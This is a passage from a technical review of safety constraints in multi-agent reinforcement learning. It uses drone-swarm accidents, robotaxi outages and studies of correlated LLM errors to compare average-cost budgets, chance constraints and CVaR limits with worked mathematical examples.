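The simplest case is a common shock. On 14 July 2023, an operator in Melbourne launched 500 light-show drones and lost 427 of them in the harbour. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, all the drones had the same wind limit of 15.6 knots and flew into wind more than twice that speed. The ground computer showed errors on 45 drones within 15 seconds of the first take-off, and on more than 400 about two minutes later. The pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time, but on this flight up to ten drones reported one. These drones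 followed programmed routes, not learned policies, but wind would affect a learning team in the same way. Similarly, a cold evening could raise demand for power at the same time in the separately controlled buildings that Tabas and colleagues study.

Agents can also fail together because they receive the same wrong information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put trading agents based on large language models into a simulated market and showed them a signal of the asset's fair value. With no other traders and neutral commentary, every order moved the price towards fair value. They then gave all agents the same stream of comments, which claimed that the signal was 25–30% too high. The share of orders that moved the price towards fair value fell to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model.

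Ross and colleagues also give a formula for what a larger population can and cannot cure. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the part of an agent's behaviour that the gap between price and fair value does not explain, and $\rho$ the average correlation of this part between agents. The variance of its average over $N$ agents is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2.$$

Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. For seven language models, the second term was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model. When the shared information was accurate, adding more of these agents brought the price closer to fair value, so correlation was not always harmful. It is still unknown whether the pattern holds outside markets.

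Robots can share a bad observation too. At a Sydney festival in 2026, 89 show drones fell into the water. In Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*, the operator blames an anomaly that reduced positional accuracy and led some drones to start emergency landings. The operator does not say in the statement whether the drones shared a faulty signal. In Melbourne, the whole swarm relied on a stationary receiver to improve the accuracy of satellite positioning from metres to centimetres, so an error at the receiver could have misled every drone.

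Identical policies strengthen both effects. Operators often install one policy on a whole fleet, as each company did in the Dallas simulation. If two agents have the same policy and role, the covariance above becomes the variance of $p(S)$, which is never negative. Agents with different policies may be prone to failure in different situations.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly language models' errors correlate on factual questions. The correlation was 0.68 between separate runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. They convert a correlation $\rho$ among $N$ agents into an equivalent number of independent agents, $N/(1 + (N-1)\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.68, ten copies of a model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than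 1.5.

When ten copies of one model traded in a simulated market, they were all right or all wrong far more often than independent agents would be. Making each copy's answers more random reduced the correlation, but no setting that preserved accuracy eliminated it. Using models from different providers does not guarantee independence either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such models pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

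In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected many of Waymo's driverless cars at once, and they all followed the same policy. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that they created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. The same procedure had worked in smaller outages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suggests that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze at once in an earthquake, flood or fire.

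A thousand cars that ask for help at once can block a city, even though one car asking alone does almost no harm. Suppose each failure in the ten-agent example is a request for help, and the support staff can handle two at a time. Agents that fail independently overload the staff in about one run in 8,800, whereas agents whose failures share a cause do so in one run in 100.

In a cascade, one failure causes the next, so agents can fail together without a common shock or a common policy. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues) gives the example of a vehicle in a formation that suddenly brakes or accelerates and sets off a chain of collisions. If each of ten agents starts a failure in 0.1% of runs, and every failure spreads to the whole team, each agent again fails in about 1% of runs, always together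 with the others.

The Melbourne accident also became a cascade. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding each other, so those that the wind pushed out of position hit their neighbours. The emergency procedure, returning to the launch site, was safe only for a few drones at a time, and according to the ATSB, ordering the whole swarm back would probably have caused many more collisions.

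Designers sometimes introduce the dependence on purpose, as with the shared coin that makes both agents in the slow-fast game go fast or slow together. Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, study the general form for cooperative teams. Before the run, one random draw selects a policy for every agent. For example, one agent could make the draw and tell the others. If each agent instead draws its own policy independently, the team can achieve only what it already could by randomising separately at each step.

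*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) shows that a shared signal of $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ bits is enough to select among $K$ joint policies, so the slow-fast game needs only one bit. Safety depends on how many agents read the same bit. With ten pairs of agents, each playing its own slow-fast game, all ten pairs go fast in about 0.1% of rounds if each pair has its own coin, but in half of the rounds if they all read one public coin. The expected reward is 35 and the expected cost is 5 in both cases, so sharing a coin across pairs adds risk without any gain.

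Designers can also overlook dependence between agents when they estimate risk. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) analyses agents that train with a learned simulation of their environment. Given the present joint state and action, the simulation draws each agent's next state separately. Even if every individual prediction is exact, the simulation misses the correlation between the agents' next states. For example, it would simulate a gust that hits ten drones at once as ten unrelated gusts. The guarantee on value-at-risk estimates in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) requires independent losses, although the estimates were also accurate in tests where independence was not guaranteed.

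### How optimisation can create the spread

A policy that is optimal under an average budget can have widely varying costs even with a single agent and no outside shocks. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, show this in an environment with one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward of 1, causes 1 unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the run. If the budget on expected damage is $c$, the optimal policy in their example goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at every step. Total damage then follows a geometric distribution:

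$$P(C \ge k) = \left(\frac{c}{1+c}\right)^k.$$

With $c = 5$, the agent goes left with probability 5/6. The damage averages exactly 5, but it is zero in 17% of runs, exceeds 5 in 33%, and reaches 15 or more in 6.5%. In the worst tenth of runs, it averages 17.6.

The agent could also go left exactly five times and then right. The expected reward and the expected damage would both still be 5, and no run would exceed the budget. But an expected-cost constraint does not favour this policy, which requires the agent to remember how much damage it has done. Most algorithms search only among policies that depend on the present state. That restriction sacrifices no reward under an expected-cost constraint, but an agent that cannot keep track of its damage can cause an average of 5 here only by randomising.

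In Castellano and colleagues' example the two policies tie. In other problems the gamble wins outright. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a team of drones reaches a crowded corridor and has three options:

| | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Go through carefully | 14 | 10 |
| Race through | 60 | 100 |

The budget on expected cost is 10. A team that always goes through carefully earns 14. A team that races in one run out of ten and waits in the other nine earns 15 on average at the same expected cost. But its CVaR, the average cost over the worst tenth of runs, is 100, compared with 10 for the careful team.

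The gamble does better than careful flying because the Lagrange multiplier penalises every unit of cost in a run equally. Whatever the multiplier's value, one run that costs 100 is penalised as much as ten runs that cost 10 each. The optimiser therefore uses the budget where each unit of cost yields the most reward. Compared with waiting, racing gains 0.5 reward per unit of extra cost and careful flying gains 0.4. If racing is worthwhile only when all the drones race, they need a shared signal to choose the same runs, so their costs also occur in the same runs.

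### How low the budget would have to be

One defence of average budgets is that a designer who fears bad runs can simply choose a lower budget. For costs that are never negative, this works in principle. Runs that cost at least $L$ contribute at least $L \cdot P(C \ge L)$ to the mean, which gives Markov's inequality:

$$P(C \ge L) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{L} \le \frac{d}{L}.$$

The inequality holds for any dependence between the agents. Setting the budget to $d = \delta L$ is enough to keep the probability of a cost of $L$ or more at or below $\delta$.

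Suppose the ten agents are allowed to fail together in at most 0.1% of runs. To guarantee this with Markov's inequality, the team's budget must be 0.01, a tenth of its present cost. The team needs this reduction if its agents share a cause of failure. If they fail independently, the probability of losing all ten was already 1 in $10^{20}$, and the team gives up reward for protection it did not need. The budget is this strict because the inequality must hold even for the most concentrated distribution, in which every run costs either zero or $L$.

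Castellano and colleagues' environment, where reward equals damage, shows how much reward this can waste. Suppose damage may reach 15 in at most 1% of runs. Markov's inequality gives a budget of 0.15, so the agent earns 0.15. The randomising policy would still satisfy the limit with a budget of 2.8 and earn 2.8. An agent that counts its left moves can go left 14 times in every run, earning 14 without the damage ever reaching 15.

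*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) applies the lowered budget to a single agent that should avoid unsafe states for a whole run. It assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, subtracts $\delta/(T+1)$ from the cost of each of the $T+1$ steps, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this limits the expected number of unsafe steps to $\delta$, which is sufficient but not necessary for the chance constraint, both for one agent and for a team.

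Discounting weakens the guarantee. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the probability of an unsafe run can be as high as

$$\delta \cdot \frac{1}{T+1} \sum_{k=0}^{T} \gamma^{-k}.$$

For a mission of 360 decisions, like those of the Dallas drones, and a discount factor of 0.99, this is about $10\delta$. An unsafe state at the last step adds only 0.027 to the discounted cost, so many of them fit within an agent's budget. Mestres and colleagues still got better practical results with discounting. To restore the original guarantee, the designer must tighten the budget by the same factor of ten.

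Training may also fail to meet a sufficiently low budget. In simulated navigation with one agent, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) found that heavier penalties on cost drove reward towards zero, while the worst tenth of runs still had an average cost above about 130. If costs are never negative, the mean over all runs must therefore be above about 13.

### When the average is the right quantity

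An average budget may be the right constraint for harms that add up and can be repaired. Suppose the ten agents are drones, a failure destroys one, and ten lost drones cost ten times as much as one. Over 10,000 independent missions, the owner loses about 1,000 drones whether or not the failures within a mission coincide. The standard deviation of that total is 31 with independent failures and 99 with the shared cause, both small compared with the total. Energy use and ordinary wear often behave this way.

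An owner might even prefer failures to share a cause if any single failure interrupts the mission, because independent failures would interrupt 9.6% of missions and the shared cause only 1%.

The argument fails when simultaneous losses do more harm than the same losses spread over time, as with the backlog in San Francisco. It also fails when one bad run ends the series, because the owner goes bankrupt or a regulator grounds the fleet. A team that loses all ten drones in 1% of missions has a 63% chance of at least one such loss within its first 100 missions, and there may be no later missions to bring the average back down.

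## Limiting the probability of a joint violation

A chance constraint directly limits the share of runs with a violation, so the designer does not have to guess how low to set a budget on average cost. With several agents, though, "the probability of a violation" can refer to different events, whose probabilities may differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Which agents, and over what period

Let $p_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ violates its limit during a run. A designer can limit each $p_i$, the probability that at least one agent violates, or the probability that all of them do. These probabilities satisfy

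$$\max_i p_i \le P(\text{at least one}) \le \sum_i p_i, \qquad P(\text{all}) \le \min_i p_i.$$

If ten agents each fail in 1% of runs, at least one fails in 1% to 10% of runs, and all ten fail in at most 1%. Both probabilities are 1% when a shared cause makes the agents always fail together. When failures are independent, the probability that at least one agent fails is close to 10%, and the probability that all ten fail is close to zero.

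Which joint event to limit depends on the harm. If any collision is unacceptable, the designer should limit the probability that at least one agent violates. If ten drones relay the same radio link and one is enough to keep it up, the harm occurs only when all ten fail. Limiting the probability that all ten violate would not prevent collisions, because keeping one drone on the ground would satisfy the limit even if the other nine collided. If support staff can handle two requests at a time, the event is three or more simultaneous requests.

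Self-interested agents can also share several chance constraints. In *Stochastic Generalized Dynamic Games with Coupled Chance Constraints* (2025), every player must satisfy all the shared constraints, each with its own tolerance. If five constraints each have a tolerance of 2%, the probability of violating at least one can still reach 10%.

The effect of a limit on the probability of a violation depends as much on the period it covers as on the agents it covers. Suppose that at each of the 360 steps of a drone mission, the probability that two drones are too close is 0.1%. If violations are independent across steps, about 30% of missions contain at least one. If every violation lasts the whole mission, only 0.1% of missions contain one. Control theorists call a limit on the probability of any violation during the whole run a joint chance constraint, where "joint" refers to the time steps,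 not the agents.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, argue that for runs of finite length, limiting the probability of any violation during the whole run is generally more meaningful. Limiting the probability at each step is popular for systems that run indefinitely, because under mild assumptions such systems are certain to become unsafe eventually. But Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, show that the probability of ever leaving the safe region can stay below a limit if the controller reduces the probability of a first violation quickly enough over time. This is possible even when a single disturbance can be arbitrarily large.

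### Counting unsafe steps

Tabas and colleagues enforce a probability limit among several self-interested agents with a small change to primal-dual training. Let $g(x)$ measure how far the joint state $x$ lies beyond a safety limit, so that $g(x) \le 0$ in safe states. In the usual scheme, the agents pay $\lambda\, g(x)$ at every step, so one step at $g = -10$ offsets ten steps at $g = 1$. Tabas and colleagues charge this instead:

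$$\lambda \left( I[g(x) \ge \ell] - \delta \right).$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is a tolerance, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, an unsafe step incurs a penalty of 0.9 and a safe step brings a reward of 0.1, so nine safe steps offset one unsafe step. The reward for a safe step is the same however far inside the limit the agents are.

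This limits a probability because the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to 1 over all steps, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I[g(x_t) \ge \ell]\right] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(g(x_t) \ge \ell) = P_\mu(g(x) \ge \ell).$$

$P_\mu$ is the probability of finding the agents in an unsafe state at a randomly chosen step, if the choice falls on step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The distribution of states at such a step is the discounted occupation measure $\mu$. If the multiplier keeps the left side at or below $\delta$, the probability on the right is at most $\delta$ too. This is Proposition 6 of Tabas and colleagues, and it holds for any number of agents. (They derive a similar penalty for CVaR.)

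The test of the penalty used two agents that move in a plane. Each agent loses reward in proportion to its squared distance from its own landmark. A shared constraint requires the sum of the agents' four coordinates to be at most zero. The landmarks lie outside the safe region, so the agents cannot both reach their landmarks without breaking the constraint. The tolerance and the permitted probability were both 0.1. Over five training runs, the agents reached a safe joint policy sooner with the indicator penalty than with the usual one.

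As a second change, Tabas and colleagues trained separate value functions for reward and cost, and combined them using the current multiplier. The multiplier changes during training, so a single prediction of reward minus cost weighted by the multiplier quickly goes out of date. With either penalty, separating the two gave the agents safer policies throughout training. This evidence is encouraging but thin, as it comes from one constraint, two agents and five runs.

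To control the probability of violating at least one of several constraints $g_1, \dots, g_m$, they propose a combined test that is true when $g_j(x) \ge \ell_j$ for all $j$. This is a slip, because that test limits only the probability of violating all the constraints at the same step. Suppose each of two pairs of drones is too close 10% of the time, but never both pairs at once. The combined test is then never true, although one pair or the other is too close 20% of the time. The test must instead be true when $g_j(x) \ge \ell_j$ for at least one $j$, and the proof of Proposition 6 works unchanged for this version.

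### From a share of time to a share of runs

Proposition 6 limits the share of discounted time that the agents spend in unsafe states, but operators usually care about the share of runs that enter an unsafe state at all. Without discounting, if 1% of the steps in runs of 100 steps are unsafe, every run may contain exactly one unsafe step, or 1% of runs may be unsafe at every step. The probability that a run contains an unsafe step is 100% in the first case and 1% in the second.

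Discounting widens the gap. With a discount factor of 0.99, all steps from $t = 230$ onwards together carry just under 10% of the total weight. Agents that stay safe until then and are unsafe at every later step therefore satisfy a limit of $\delta = 0.1$, even if they do this in every run.

One way to get a guarantee for whole runs is to make the limit on single steps much stricter. Let $K$ be the number of unsafe steps in a run of $H$ steps. The run is unsafe if $K \ge 1$. Because $K$ is a whole number, the indicator $I[K \ge 1]$ is never larger than $K$, and taking averages gives

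$$P(K \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[K] = \sum_{t=1}^{H} P(x_t \text{ is unsafe}).$$

Wachi and colleagues describe how earlier work used the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, to replace a limit on the probability of an unsafe run with a limit on the sum of the violation probabilities at each step. To keep unsafe runs to at most 1% over 360 steps, the designer can limit the probability of a violation at each step to 1 in 36,000. The same bound applies across agents, so if ten agents split that limit equally, each agent's probability of a violation can be at most 1 in 360,000 per step.

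How much does this waste? The expected count factors exactly into

$$\mathbb{E}[K] = P(K \ge 1) \cdot \mathbb{E}[K \mid K \ge 1],$$

so the bound is too high by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in an unsafe run. If every violation lasts one step and never recurs, the bound is exact. If drones that come too close stay too close for a minute, or 20 steps, it is 20 times too high. A team that used the bound to stay below 1% would then have unsafe runs only 0.05% of the time, and would probably give up reward for the difference. A shared cause adds to the waste when the designer also sums over agents: a gust that pushes ten drones out of position for 20 steps counts 200 times. Schmid and colleagues note that the bound is especially conservative over long runs, which leave more time for repeated violations.

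### Charging only for the first violation

The overcounting disappears if the agents pay for the first unsafe step of a run and for no other. This requires one bit of memory. Let $m_t$ be 1 as long as the run has stayed safe. At the first unsafe step it drops to 0, and it stays there. The cost is then

$$\psi_t = m_{t-1} - m_t,$$

with $m = 1$ before the run starts. If a run goes safe, safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe, the memory bit is 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the cost is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The total cost of a run is 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if not, so

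$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \psi_t\right] = P(\text{the run contains a violation}).$$

A chance constraint on whole runs is therefore an expected-cost constraint with budget $\delta$, on a state that includes the memory bit. The state needs this bit because it determines whether the next unsafe step incurs a cost. Value functions, linear programs and the Lagrange multiplier then work as before, with no conservative bound. Schmid and colleagues use the bit for runs of fixed length, and Cordiano and colleagues add the first-violation cost to cover infinite runs as well. The cost must not be discounted, even if the reward is.

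Schmid and colleagues assign a penalty to any run that violates the safety constraint and compute the best policy for that penalty by working backwards from the last step. They then search for the smallest penalty that makes the policy safe enough. The final policy may be a mixture, in which one of two deterministic policies is chosen at random before the run.

All of this theory is for a single controller. The cost carries over to a joint policy because the sum does not depend on which agent acts. One bit of memory is enough to track whether at least one agent has violated the constraint, or whether all agents have violated it at the same step. Tracking whether every agent has violated it at some point in the run requires one bit per agent, which for ten agents means 1,024 possible memory states.

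Independent agents may not know the value of the bit after deployment. A drone may not know that two others came too close on the far side of the city, so somebody has to broadcast the bit or the agents have to act without it. Strong duality, which Cordiano and colleagues prove for one controller, can also fail when agents randomise separately, as the slow-fast game shows. The game's only cost is 1, when both agents go fast, so its budget of 0.5 is also a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.5$, and the duality gap of 0.41 remains.

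### Why rare violations make gradients noisy

Agents that do not know the transition probabilities have to learn from sampled runs. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived the gradient of the safety probability for one agent. When several agents draw their actions independently, the logarithm of the joint action's probability is a sum over agents, so the formula splits. For agent $i$ with policy parameters $\theta_i$ it becomes

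$$\nabla_{\theta_i} P(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\left[ G \sum_t \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid s_t) \right],$$

where $G$ is 1 if the whole run was safe and 0 otherwise. Each agent makes the actions it took in safe runs more likely. Apart from its own record of states and actions, it needs only one shared number per run.

The sum over $t$ has mean zero, so subtracting 1 from $G$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Safe runs then contribute nothing, and each unsafe run lowers the probability of the actions taken in it. If 1% of runs are unsafe, a batch of 100 contains one unsafe run on average, and the estimated gradient is zero when it contains none.

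The estimate of the violation probability $p$ has the same weakness. With $N$ runs, its variance relative to $p^2$ is

$$\frac{1-p}{pN}.$$

With a violation probability of $p = 0.01$ and $N = 100$ runs, the standard error of the estimate is about as large as $p$. Reducing it to a tenth of $p$ takes 9,900 runs, or about 100,000 at $p = 0.001$, so stricter limits need more data to check. With ten agents the gradient is noisier still, because an unsafe run also discourages the actions of agents that did not contribute to the violation.

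Mestres and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough to keep a single agent close to its limit throughout training. At each update, their algorithm takes the step closest to the reward gradient that still satisfies a local safety condition, which it estimates from fresh runs. By their formula, estimating the violation probability to within half a percentage point, with a 1% chance of error per update, takes about 480,000 runs. That is the worst case, and about 2,600 runs achieve the same accuracy if the true probability is near 1%. The number of runs they require to estimate the gradient also grows with the number of policy parameters, and the chance of error adds up over updates.

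### Learning from runs that stay safe

Three methods from 2026 reduce this problem by using information from runs without violations. All three are for single agents.

Canary, by Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaces the 0-or-1 indicator with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the episode cost. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, implies that the cost exceeds $L$ with probability at most $\delta$ whenever

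$$\mu + \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}} \le L.$$

For $\delta = 0.02$ the square root is 7, so the mean must lie seven standard deviations below the limit. The agent also tracks the cost so far so that it can estimate the variance step by step. Every run with some cost now helps the agent learn, whether or not its total cost exceeds the limit.

Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with a method that uses the indicator and another that limits CVaR, with a permitted violation probability of 2%. In EcoAnt a legged robot has to save battery, in PointGoal a robot has to avoid hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. Each entry in the table gives the violation probability and the reward, averaged over the second half of training and over 30 training runs:

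| | Canary | Indicator | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 0.2%, reward 81 | 3.0%, reward 203 | 3.8%, reward 123 |
| PointGoal | 1.1%, reward 4.0 | 6.0%, reward 12.1 | 1.5%, reward 6.4 |
| IcyLake | 1.6%, reward 0.67 | 4.1%, reward 0.96 | 2.0%, reward 0.93 |

Only Canary's average was below 2% in all three tasks, but it also earned the least reward of the three methods in each. Much of the lost reward is due to Cantelli's inequality, whose bound must hold for even the worst distribution with the given mean and variance. Assuming a normal distribution instead would be far too optimistic, and in EcoAnt it would have underestimated the violation probability by a factor of two million.

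For a team, $\sigma^2$ includes the covariances between the agents' costs, so shared causes affect Canary's test but not a budget on the mean. For the ten agents that each fail in 1% of runs, with $\delta = 0.02$, the left side of the test is 2.3 if they fail independently and 7.1 if their failures share a cause. With $L = 5$, the independent team passes and the team with the shared cause is rejected. Strictly speaking, this rejection is a mistake, because that team's total cost exceeds 5 in only 1% of runs, below the allowed 2%.

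*SteinGate* by Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) compares the whole distribution of episode costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. It first divides each cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. The reference specifies how many runs should have zero cost, how many may reach 1, and how the costs in between should be distributed. A statistic called the Stein discrepancy measures how far the costs in between depart from this pattern, without estimating their density. The method adds a penalty for too many violations or too few zero-cost runs. If the resulting risk estimate is below a threshold, the next update increases reward; otherwise, it only reduces cost.

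In a navigation task called CarGoal1, SteinGate kept 99.8% of episodes within the budget late in training, compared with 26% for a method with an expected-cost constraint. In the episodes within budget, average reward was 12.7 for SteinGate, 22.9 for the expected-cost method and 3.2 for a method that models the extreme tail of the cost distribution. Chemingui and colleagues report that SteinGate enforced the limit even with 8 episodes per batch. At a violation probability of 1%, 92% of batches this small would contain no violations, so the method has to rely mostly on costs below the budget.

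Both methods therefore depend on near misses. Tangri and Calliess state that Canary's estimates are stable only if costs are common. If ten agents incur costs only when a power cut stops them all, no smaller costs come before the power cut, and batches without one look perfectly safe.

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, take another route and learn the transition probabilities. They extend the state by the remaining budget $b$, which starts at $L$ and shrinks with every cost. Let $q_h(s, b)$ be the probability that the budget runs out by the end if the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$. Then, leaving out their discounting,

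$$q_h(s, b) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; q_{h+1}\big(s',\, b - c(s, a)\big),$$

where $a$ is the action the policy takes in $s$ with budget $b$. At the end, $q$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. The calculation runs backwards from there. To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the initial budget down and every cost up, which can only overstate the risk.

The agent samples each state-action pair equally often and constructs a set of plausible transition probabilities. At each step of the recursion it uses the member of the set that gives the highest risk. One data set can then certify any policy in the class, so the agent does not need new runs for each candidate. The number of samples grows as

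$$\frac{|S|\,|A|}{1-\gamma} \left( \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2 \varepsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\rho^2} \right),$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward, and $\rho$ is the margin by which the comparison policy meets the limit. Lu and Yi proved that no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The part that depends on $\varepsilon$ is the same as for learning without constraints. So a chance constraint need not make learning much more expensive, provided the agent can sample any state and action at will. The theorem also assumes a planner that finds a nearly optimal certified policy, and says nothing about how long the planning takes.

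A test with a battery in a small power network allowed a 15% probability of too much overload. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, the method found the best policy in all 60 trials. A rival method, which used Markov's inequality to lower the expected-cost budget, returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With exact knowledge of the network, the rival's reward would be only 0.2% below the best, so its main disadvantage in this test was that it needed more samples.

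For a team, $|A|$ is the number of joint actions (59,049 for ten drones with three speed commands each), and the method would have to sample every joint action in every joint state. Each drone would also need to know how much of the team's budget remains.

### The violations that remain

No chance constraint limits how severe the permitted violations are. The first-violation cost counts only the first collision in a run, so after it the constraint gives an optimal policy that conditions on the memory bit no incentive to avoid more. SteinGate likewise treats a run that slightly exceeds the budget the same as one that exceeds it a hundredfold.

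Optimisation can also lead to deliberate violations. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has to reach its target safely in 60% of runs while using little energy. The standard optimal policy sometimes abandons the delivery because failed runs use less energy. The paper's remedy is to count energy only in successful runs. This cut their average energy use from 21.8 to 19.7 units, and the robot no longer gained anything by failing. However, the remedy doesn't limit what happens in failed runs.

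In the example of the drones at the crowded corridor, going through carefully earns 14 at a cost of 10, and racing earns 60 at a cost of 100. Under a chance constraint that lets the cost exceed 10 in 10% of runs, the best policy races in 10% of runs and goes through carefully in the rest, which earns 18.6 on average. If the drones could also make a reckless manoeuvre that earns 61 at a cost of 1,000, the best policy would use it instead of racing and earn 18.7 on average. The violation probability would still be 10%, but the average cost would rise from 19 to 109. The designer could add a second chance constraint that lets the cost exceed 100 in at most 1% of runs, but the cost in that 1% would still have no limit.

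## Limiting the average of the worst outcomes

CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, depends on how costly bad runs are as well as how common they are. Suppose the drones at the crowded corridor must keep the average cost of their worst tenth of runs at or below 20. If they otherwise go through carefully, at a cost of 10, they can race in at most 1.1% of runs, for an average reward of 14.5 over all runs. If they instead used the reckless manoeuvre, which costs 1,000, they could do so in only 0.1% of runs, for an average reward of 14.05. The best policy therefore sometimes races but never uses the reckless manoeuvre, whereas the best policy under the chance constraint used the reckless manoeuvre and never raced.

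### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

CVaR is awkward to optimise directly, because a change of policy also changes which runs are the worst ones. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, solved this problem for investment portfolios with the formula introduced earlier, written here with a threshold $z$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \left\{ z + \frac{\mathbb{E}[(C - z)_+]}{\alpha} \right\}.$$

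Here $(C-z)_+$ is the excess, the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold $z$, or zero if it doesn't.

For any threshold $z$, $C \le z + (C-z)_+$. Averaging both sides over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs gives CVaR on the left. On the right, the average excess $(C-z)_+$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[(C-z)_+]/\alpha$, because these runs cannot contain more excess than all runs together. The expression in braces is therefore at least CVaR for every $z$. The two are equal when $z$ is the value at risk, because each of the worst runs then has $C \ge z$ and no other run has any excess.

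For the three-outcome distribution from earlier (cost 0 in 80% of runs, 10 in 15% and 50 in 5%), the minimum lies at $z = 10$ when $\alpha = 0.1$. Raising $z$ by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts $P(C > z)/\alpha$ from the second, so each unit between 0 and 10 lowers the sum by 1, and each unit between 10 and 50 raises it by 0.5. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions with jumps like this one, which arise whenever somebody estimates risk from a finite number of simulated runs.

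For safety constraints, the useful consequence is that $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ holds exactly when some threshold $z$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[(C - z)_+] \le \alpha\,(d - z).$$

For a fixed $z$, this is an expected-cost constraint on the excess, with budget $\alpha(d-z)$. A tail limit is therefore an ordinary average limit with one extra variable, $z$. No value of $z$ accepts a policy whose CVaR is above the limit, but a poor choice can reject a policy that satisfies it. In the example with $d = 30$, the expected excess at $z = 10$ is 2, which equals the budget. At $z = 0$ the expected excess is 4 and the budget is 3, so the same joint policy fails.

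Using the excess to update the Lagrange multiplier also makes the multiplier respond to shared causes of failure, which it did not do before. Suppose the ten agents each fail in 1% of runs, and the CVaR of their worst 1% of runs is limited to 2. With $z = 1$, the budget for the expected excess is 0.01. The expected excess is 0.0044 if the agents fail independently and 0.09 if they all fail together. Only the second value is over the budget, so training raises the multiplier only for the team that fails together.

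### Why the team needs its cost so far

The excess of a whole run is not a sum of separate step costs. With a threshold of 10, a step that costs 5 adds nothing to the excess of a run that has cost nothing else, but adds 5 to a run that has already cost 10. The best action can therefore depend on the cost so far, which the state must include. Write $y$ for this running total and $\lambda$ for the multiplier. For a fixed threshold, a central controller can work backwards from the end of the run:

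$$V_t(s, y) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s',\, y + c(s,a))\big] \right\}, \qquad V_{H+1}(s, y) = -\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(y - z)_+.$$

The first $z$ units of cost incur no penalty, and every further unit incurs a penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that is ten times the penalty per unit under a limit on average cost with the same multiplier. The designer can penalize each step for the amount it adds to the excess over $z$, rather than applying the whole penalty at the end, which gives learning agents earlier feedback.

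A controller that only minimises expected excess never needs to randomise. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, for a fixed starting threshold, the expected excess is linear in the action probabilities, so one of the pure actions is always at least as good as a mixture. A controller with a separate reward and a constraint on CVaR can still need to randomise, as in the corridor example.

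For runs without a fixed end, value functions usually come from applying a one-step equation repeatedly until the values settle. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) proves that for the standard version of the extended problem, the only bounded solution of that equation is zero everywhere, so that solution can't be used to choose an action. The paper replaces the equation with one that spreads the reward over the run.

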